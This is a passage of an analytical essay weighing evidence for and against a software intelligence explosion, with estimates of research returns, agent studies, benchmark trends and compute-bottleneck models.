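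Some evidence of diminishing returns is weaker than his. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares rising research spending with the yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top.

Thorstad's remaining reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. The slowest steps limit a program's speed, just as weak links limit an economy's output. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build. These limits count heavily against growth through many orders of magnitude but less against an explosion in Chan's sense, since a tenfold speed-up would still produce ten years of AI progress in one.

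Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

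Bostrom assumed that computing power doubled every 18 months under a roughly constant research effort, which would mean that improvement was getting easier. Thorstad rightly replies that the effort rose 18-fold. But even with that rise, growth would accelerate if intelligence kept pace with transistor counts. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore rests mainly on his claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than transistor counts.

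### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute. A reader of their announcement objected that running identical copies of an AI is unlike hiring people with different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini answered that a company hiring more and more engineers has to accept less talented ones, whereas every copy of an imaginary engineer called Ava would be as good as the first, and each could retrain and develop new ideas. The reader replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

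In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam tried to settle such questions with data from AI companies. He concluded that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is today to sustain itself, let alone run away.

One of the findings behind his argument, as Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, recalls, is that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. These figures alone, without the rest of his model, lead to a similar result. If experiments rise with tokens raised to a power *a*, then:

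124^*a* = 1.6, so *a* = ln 1.6 / ln 124 ≈ 0.1

Now suppose that software becomes twice as efficient, so that the same chips produce twice as many tokens. The number of experiments rises by a tenth of a doubling, or about 7%. If each doubling of experiments brings one to two doublings of efficiency, then each doubling of efficiency leads to a further 0.1 to 0.2 doublings, but the loop needs at least one to sustain itself.

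The table shows that the exponent makes an enormous difference, although the input is research labour in the first two rows and tokens in the last.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Effect of doubling the input | Input needed to double the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Chan and colleagues' calculation | Output rises 2.6-fold | 1.6 times as much |
| 1 | Eth and Davidson's illustration | Output rises 2-fold | Twice as much |
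| 0.5 | For comparison | Output rises 1.4-fold | 4 times as much |
| 0.1 | OpenAI's tokens and experiments | Output rises 1.07-fold | About 1,000 times as much |

Naam adds that in the clearest experiments with large teams of AI agents, adding agents sped up work on many problems but did much less to make harder problems solvable. The gains were logarithmic or weaker, so each tenfold increase in agents brought the same small improvement or a shrinking one. He thinks a self-sustaining loop would probably need new conceptual breakthroughs, and he doubts more copies of today's models would supply them.

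The weakness in Naam's calibration is that OpenAI's figures come from a company where people still direct the research and share a limited supply of chips. Researchers with only so many hours to plan experiments cannot run 124 times as many, however many tokens they use. The extra tokens may also have improved the experiments without adding to their number. Full automation would remove the human limit but not the shortage of chips, so the strength of an automated loop could be well above 0.2. Naam calls his calibration tentative and says he could be wrong.

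Naam's account of what AI can do unaided also became outdated quickly. In September he stressed that OpenAI's models reached an 80% success rate only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. By October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the models completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

### Why adoption may take decades

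Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts from the different speeds at which invention, innovation and diffusion proceed, and it does not depend on a weak feedback loop. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which allows for enormous effects. Narayanan, in slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the stages with programming. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with built-in AI. Individuals then begin to make simple apps with it. People adapt their habits and organisations to what has become possible only later, perhaps with software made for a single person.

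AI methods can improve very fast without speeding up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail decades behind what the technology can do in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations, professions and regulators need time to change. They also distrust benchmarks as a guide to economic effects. An AI that passes a law exam shows progress in AI methods, but exam questions differ from lawyers' daily work.

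The essay also distinguishes intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago but are far more powerful, mainly because they have better tools and institutions. On this view, a highly intelligent AI becomes powerful only as it gains control over money, machines and decisions, and people can choose how much control to give it.

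*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects do not make a technology continuous with earlier ones. The objection is logically valid, but it gives no reason to expect faster adoption. Falling costs might provide one. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a given AI task falls fourfold a year, a task that costs a billion dollars today will cost about $250,000 in six years and $1,000 in ten. Even if AI capabilities stopped advancing, almost anyone could then afford today's most expensive AI tasks. But price was never the main obstacle in hospitals and courts, so cheap AI would probably spread much more slowly there than in some other places.

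AI already spreads quickly within the AI industry. A company can adopt its own coding agents without waiting for a regulator or a customer, and a software explosion would need no wider adoption. Slow diffusion therefore offers little protection against an explosion inside a company, though it might delay the effects outside. How long the delay would last depends on whether people could keep control of the resulting systems. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people could, and critics reject this assumption more often than any other they make.

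The two have kept their thesis. In May 2025 they argued in a newsletter post, *AGI is not a milestone*, that no capability threshold would lead to sudden effects, and Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) announced a January event at which Kapoor would present the original argument. But they have since begun to test directly whether AI can automate AI research, which they do describe as a milestone.

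For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, graphics processors and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The papers' original authors reviewed the results, scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

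The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but their judgement was poor. They proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them based on low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half their budget. When automated reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the study tests judgement, which benchmarks with checkable answers leave out.

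### Is there a scale to explode along?

The most radical objection is that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning far above the human level. Walsh made a version of this objection in 2016. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he asked how anyone would measure the predicted growth in intelligence and why it should take off at the human level. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy examined Walsh's six arguments and reached similar conclusions, but considered a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

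Chollet went further in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body, environment and culture, so no mind is intelligent in general. He also argued that most human ability lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains, and that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though the effort put into it has grown exponentially.

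The claim about science is still a serious argument, and much the same as Thorstad's point about ideas. The claim that intelligence is always specialised looks weaker, because a single language model can now write software, translate and prove theorems. Chollet himself proposed a measure of intelligence in 2019, which Thorstad describes as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Chollet built a set of abstract puzzles to test this. Such a measure lets researchers say that one machine is more intelligent than another, but it does not show that a machine could be far more intelligent than people.

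Genewein and colleagues treat machine intelligence as a continuum with Universal AI, a theoretical ideal that researchers can define mathematically, at its far end. Defining that endpoint does not establish how much practical advantage each step toward it would bring.

Even a meaningful scale for intelligence would not guarantee an explosion. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, supposes that machine design resembles chess, where each further gain takes much more computation. If intelligence *I* improves at a rate proportional to log *I*, it grows roughly as *T* log *T* over a time *T*, barely faster than a straight line. The author finds such diminishing returns very plausible but admits that nobody knows. Sceptics have been misled by arguments from computational difficulty before. Gwern notes that an earlier essay by Naam used protein folding as its example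 of a problem that would hold AI back, and cites AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample.

Those who expect an explosion can also avoid the problem of general intelligence. Thorstad acknowledges that it may be possible to restate Chalmers's argument without that concept. The feedback loop requires only that AI keep getting better at AI research. The objection about scales would then apply to the later question of whether the resulting AI is superintelligent at everything else.

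### What the events of 2026 changed

In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Naam reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation included a machine-checked proof.

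These results count against the idea that AI can only match what people already know. They also fit poorly with the expectation in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI could surpass people by as much as it has in chess at only a few real-world intellectual tasks. They provide almost no evidence about adoption, because producing a proof doesn't depend on customers or regulators.

Whether these proofs make an intelligence explosion more likely depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Noah Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the two are very similar, because both contain many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to look. Naam had expected superhuman results in mathematics because computers can check proofs quickly and almost perfectly, which lets an AI learn from unlimited practice. An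 AI can also quickly check whether a change makes a small model train faster, but it cannot so easily check whether a research question is worth a month of work, and the agents in Narayanan and Kapoor's experiment failed at that judgment. The proofs do not resolve Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth, because solving a hard problem once does not show that each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

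The Remote Labor Index provides more direct evidence of the gap between models and useful work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5.

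That rise weakens the argument that benchmark progress is a poor guide to paid work, because this benchmark consists of paid work. The range of projects also makes it harder to maintain that AI improves only at isolated skills, though improvement across them does not prove that general intelligence is a single quantity. The rise is not evidence of an intelligence explosion, because a score that starts near zero can multiply quickly under steady progress, and people still led the development of these models.

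The claim that adoption will be slow holds up best against the test. A client may keep hiring people for years after an AI could do the job, and the index does not measure how many clients have switched. World output still grows by about 3% a year, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but growth would also look like this in the early years of a fast takeoff, as in the earlier example where AI output triples every year.

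## Do research gains outrun diminishing returns?

Thorstad and Davidson both accept that new ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about whether AI would add research effort fast enough to make up for it. In the standard model, this depends on whether *r*, the returns to research, is above 1.

### How researchers estimate *r*

Estimates of *r* come from the record of human research. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, then

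*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Both rates have to be in doublings per year, or in logarithms, because *r* compares doublings with doublings. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year, a common estimate for language models. That is 1.58 doublings. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.34-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT, according to figures that Tadepalli cites, which is 1.23 doublings. Then:

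*r* = 1.58 / 1.23 ≈ 1.3

The result depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, or 0.3 doublings, which would give an *r* of about 5. If effort includes the compute OpenAI used for experiments, it grew by about 1.66 doublings a year, and *r* falls to 0.95. OpenAI's own staff is too narrow a measure because its researchers also use ideas from universities and rival companies. But much of the wider sector's work has little to do with the best models.

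### Estimates from past research

The older evidence comes from other industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) documented the rising research effort that Thorstad points to, in computer hardware, farming and drug development. This rise means that β in Jones's law is above zero, but *r* can still be well above 1, and for chips it is about 5. That value counts spending on equipment as well as people. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would add only labour, so Chan and colleagues expect a lower *r* for them.

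Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied the method to software. They estimated an *r* of 0.83 for computer chess, so automated research on chess programs would probably slow down. The data for chess are unusually good because ratings show the programs' strength year by year, while in most areas of AI researchers have only an average growth rate. But chess is a narrow field and may have fewer improvements left to find than AI as a whole.

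Eth and Davidson compared how fast efficiency and research inputs had grown in several areas of AI, and estimated *r* at between 1 and 4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) then made separate estimates for three subfields, using publications to measure research effort. The table shows these alongside the estimate that Davidson and Houlden used in their simulation. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals and others are judgements.

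| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI software | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
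| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the language model estimate has a range entirely above 1, but it relies on a count of publications on language, which leaves out work in neighbouring fields. The transformer, for example, uses a technique that came from image recognition. Including those fields would raise *r* if they grew more slowly than language research and lower it if they grew faster.

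### From 17 months to 23 years

Chan and colleagues based their 17-month estimate for a tenfold pace on Ho and Whitfill's results. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
2. A tenfold growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings.
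3. At the recent pace, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.
4. Nine doublings, each 76% as long as the last, take about 17 months.

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But the same numbers imply infinite efficiency two months later, at 19 months, so the tenfold pace comes close to the point where the model has to fail. The inputs also don't quite match, because a doubling every 4.5 months means efficiency grows more than sixfold a year, while Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models assumes about threefold. Using the sixfold rate for both would raise *r* for language models and shorten the 17 months.

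A correction that Ho and Whitfill make themselves has a much larger effect in the other direction. They estimate that about two thirds of the money for AI research goes to compute and one third to people. In a simple model with those shares:

research effort = (compute for experiments)^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

If AI doubles the labour while the number of chips stays fixed, research effort rises by only 26%, a third of a doubling. The feedback is then a third as strong, so *r*/3, rather than *r*, has to exceed 1. Dividing Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by three gives about 0.4 to 0.6.

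If λ in Chan and colleagues' calculation is also divided by three, each doubling takes about 46% longer than the last. Nine doublings then take more than 23 years instead of 17 months. Neither figure includes any jump in speed at the moment of full automation. The correction assumes that labour can partly replace compute, but researchers disagree about how easily.

### How fast software really improves

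Estimates of *r* also depend on how fast efficiency has been growing, which nobody knows well. In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and found central estimates ranging from threefold to 20-fold a year. His own guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different stages of training. The best-known threefold estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's tenfold guess also includes post-training, in which developers teach the pre-trained model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute to support a reliable estimate.

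The methods also have different weaknesses. One approach tracks how much compute models need to reach a chosen level of capability, but often only a handful of models reach that level. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold a year, which is clearly an accident of the two release dates.

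Statistical models avoid such accidents by fitting many systems at once, but they need stronger assumptions. One of Ho's own papers assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill objected that this could badly distort the result, and true growth might be up to nine times slower. Developers may also tune models to benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

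The next table shows what each rate of progress would imply for *r*. The middle column assumes research effort grows as fast as staff at the leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The last column also counts compute for experiments as research effort, which raises the growth to about 3.2-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r*, counting staff only | *r*, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
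| 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.2-fold | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Going from threefold to tenfold a year roughly doubles *r*, which would make an explosion look much more likely. But Ho doubts that research produced all of these gains. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out in late 2024, almost six years after GPT-2. At tenfold a year, its software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

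Better data may explain much of the difference. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers used to train models on raw web pages, but now use carefully filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They spend heavily on this data, and one supplier, Surge AI, has had more than $1 billion in revenue.

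Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Studies usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so distillation looks like an enormous gain in efficiency, but it does little to help a company surpass its best existing model. Data can't be the whole explanation because some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

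If much of the gain comes from data, estimating *r* from the number of researchers attributes to them what data suppliers and larger models contributed. An explosion could still happen if AI learned to produce better training data itself, for instance by designing new practice problems that a computer can check.

Some gains also appear only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older neural networks and compared them with a modern transformer. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. They trace most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Of the 6,930-fold gain they account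 for, only about 2.6-fold did not depend on scale. If only that 2.6-fold gain counted, *r* would be about 0.1.

That figure is too pessimistic as a forecast. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^18 calculations, and they extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large. They didn't measure gains from post-training, and they took their figure for data from other studies. Researchers may also have found mainly ideas that suit large runs because they expected more compute every year. Ho weighed faster progress against its dependence on scale and now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did, but he doesn't rule one out.

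### Tadepalli's two returns

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires the returns for efficiency and capability to both exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates them at 1.07 and 3.45, respectively, so efficiency only barely meets the condition. Slowing efficiency gains by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

The efficiency estimate uses the same ratio as before, but mainly with inference efficiency, which determines how many AI workers a given set of chips can run. Tadepalli gives half the weight to falling prices for a fixed score on a science exam, after removing the effect of better chips, and splits the other half equally among three studies of training efficiency, including the one by Gundlach and colleagues that found a 2.6-fold gain. The weighted average is about 2.5-fold growth a year, slightly faster than the 2.4-fold growth in research staff.

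Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, so people do the rest. In METR's test suite, long tasks become rarer at a fairly regular rate, so each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. If people did half the work, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two, but it would never reach zero.

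The research tasks that AI can't do limit how much it can raise total research output. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, AI that can do half of all research tasks could raise a company's research output about sixfold at most, even with unlimited compute. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370-fold.

Tadepalli assumes that the time horizon doubles every 131 days, as it has since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. On those figures, each doubling of research effort divides the human share by about 2.5 and multiplies the limit on research output by about 11. An 11-fold increase is nearly 3.5 doublings, which is where the 3.45 comes from.

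This looks comfortably above 1, but it is based on little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks used to fit the curve take a person more than four hours, and none takes more than 18.5 hours. If the fit includes everything longer than one hour, the capability return drops from 3.45 to about 1.4. Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution for AI research tasks, so Tadepalli borrowed the value of 0.61 from GATE.

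To allow for this uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of runs, the capability return in 85%, and both were above 1 in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect scattered studies of past progress.

The simulation is more informative about the relative importance of its inputs, and the rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

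If an AI does a task better than any person, the model treats it as doing the task more efficiently. The model would therefore underestimate the chance of an explosion if an AI's outstanding judgement about which ideas to pursue mattered more than a gain in efficiency.

### What one more point of capability is worth

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop sustains itself at today's level of automation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three numbers:

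- **The returns to research.** They take both efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, so *r* is 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Across past models, a 1% increase in training compute went with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index. They assume that a 1% gain in efficiency has the same effect.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much research productivity rises when AI gains one point. They have almost no direct evidence for it.

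Nobody knows how much each new point speeds up research, so they calculate how large the speedup would have to be. At 0.065 points for each 1% of efficiency, another point takes about 15% more efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort if *r* is 1. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each new point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

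For a rough comparison with reality, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit for engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

Productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and labour is only part of what research needs.

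They also think the effect is growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the past can be much smaller than the effect of the newest systems. The 9% therefore doesn't show how far away the threshold is.

The threshold depends on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and the other inputs stay the same, *r* rises to about 1.6 and the threshold falls to roughly 9%, close to the estimate. At tenfold a year it falls to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If that work now makes up a large part of research spending, *r* is lower and the threshold higher, unless efficiency has sped up too.

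Even a loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double. The growth spurt would then end unless AI also began to improve the other process. AI might also improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, but more slowly at most other work.

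### Where the studies really disagree

Cunningham and colleagues' result is compatible with an *r* above 1, because they measure a loop in which people still do much of the research. On their figures, doubling software efficiency raises research productivity by a little over half a doubling. Under full automation, it would double the AI workforce, so if research needed only labour, the loop would be almost twice as strong as it is now. The loop would then only just sustain itself with their *r* of 1, but would accelerate strongly with Ho and Whitfill's *r* of 1.89 for language models.

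The more serious disagreements are about the inputs. Eth and Davidson, and Ho and Whitfill, rely on training efficiency, while Tadepalli relies mainly on the cost of running models. The studies also measure research effort differently, by publications, staff or spending, and combine growth rates from different years. Tadepalli's price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures begin in late 2022. None of these studies has data on research with a fixed stock of chips, because compute grew rapidly throughout. Some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make their estimates of *r* too high.

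AI companies already hold much of the data that could narrow these differences. The most valuable data would be the compute used to train each model since 2024 and the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance. Researchers could use these to calculate efficiency growth at the largest scales, which matters most in Tadepalli's simulation and also changes Cunningham and colleagues' threshold.

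A breakdown of research spending into staff, experiments and AI labour would show how fast research effort is growing, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending for AI labour. To measure how much a gain in model capability adds to research output, they suggest a trial that gives some researchers a more capable model and compares their output with that of the rest. Companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

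## Would computing power, data or time stop the feedback?

An *r* above 1 would not guarantee an explosion, because a shortage of chips, data or time could slow or stop the feedback. Testing ideas takes chips, training takes data, and each new model takes months to produce. The standard model leaves these inputs out.

### A ceiling set by chips

Economists often use the constant-elasticity production function to describe how well one input can replace another:

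*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute for experiments, and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters, and ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the scarce input limits progress, as in the economy with ten tasks.

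Tom Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gives the two inputs equal weight, sets ρ to −0.2 and keeps the chips fixed:

*Y* = [0.5 + 0.5*L*^(−0.2)]^(−5)

If labour grows a thousandfold, *L*^(−0.2) shrinks to 0.25 and the pace rises about tenfold. If labour grows without limit, that term vanishes and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. No number of AI researchers, however brilliant, could then make software progress more than about 30 times as fast. The table shows how the pace depends on ρ:

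| Research labour, compared with today | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No limit |

Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between 2 and 100. Sceptics who borrow a value from American manufacturing get a ceiling of about six. Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that a shortage of compute would therefore matter mainly late in an explosion. The table supports this for the first tenfold increase in labour, but after a thousandfold increase the pace with a ρ of −0.2 is only a third of the pace with a ρ of 0.

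The ceiling also depends on α, the weight of compute. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds. Using that share for α lowers the ceiling from 32 to slightly below 8, the median initial speed-up that Forethought assumed when it simulated an explosion.

A ceiling becomes a bigger problem as ideas get harder to find. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every six months, β is 1, and unlimited AI labour immediately raises the pace 32-fold. The first doubling takes six days. Each one after that takes twice as long as the last, because extra labour can no longer make up for the harder ideas. Software becomes 32 times as efficient within six months, which would have taken two and a half years at the original pace. But the feedback does not sustain itself. The sixth doubling takes another six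 months, and the tenth takes eight years.

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust the economic estimates. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase is a huge extrapolation. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because businesses invent new methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. That normally takes years, but fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than improving their ability. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

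He adds that AI research has options that factories lack. AI researchers can test ideas on small models, while a washing-machine factory can't learn much by making tiny washing machines. Researchers can also stop unpromising experiments early or improve the tools around a finished model. An explosion would need only one of these routes to avoid the shortage of compute.

These arguments make the usual values of ρ less credible, but they don't provide a measured value to replace them. Davidson, who argues against the objection, gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, gives roughly a 15% chance of the same software progress in a year, which falls within Davidson's range.

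### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI companies instead of borrowing it from factories. They first worked out when progress would accelerate if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the notation of Jones's law, with γ as the weight of compute:

| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for an explosion | Meaning |
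|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | *r* must be above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β | *r* must be above 1/(1 − γ), or 3 if γ is two thirds |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas must get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because, if it held, human researchers alone could cause an explosion. So if σ is below 1, an *r* above 1 is not enough to cause one.

To estimate σ, they assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of chips and staff for their research. This gives:

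ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

Here *H* is the number of staff, *w* is their wage and *p* is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the study period. If each 1% fall in its relative price led companies to use more than 1% extra compute per employee, σ is above 1 and the two inputs are substitutes.

Their data cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. In a second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's best model, and measured the supply of such experiments as research compute divided by training compute. Chips became cheaper, but the best models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive. In this version, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in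 the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. When they calculated compute prices differently, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

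The choice between the two versions matters more than the exact value of σ. If researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed capability, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so the condition for an explosion is again an *r* above 1. But if experiments must keep pace with the best models, better software doesn't help, because it improves the experiments and the models they must match by the same factor.

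As evidence that small experiments can drive progress, Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but it did not. On the other side, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and recalls many changes that looked good in small runs but not in large ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson treats the usefulness of small experiments as a key point of disagreement about a software explosion.

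The question is hard to settle from past spending, because companies increased staff, experiments and training runs together. A company could learn more by limiting some teams to small experiments and checking how many of their ideas still worked at full scale.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

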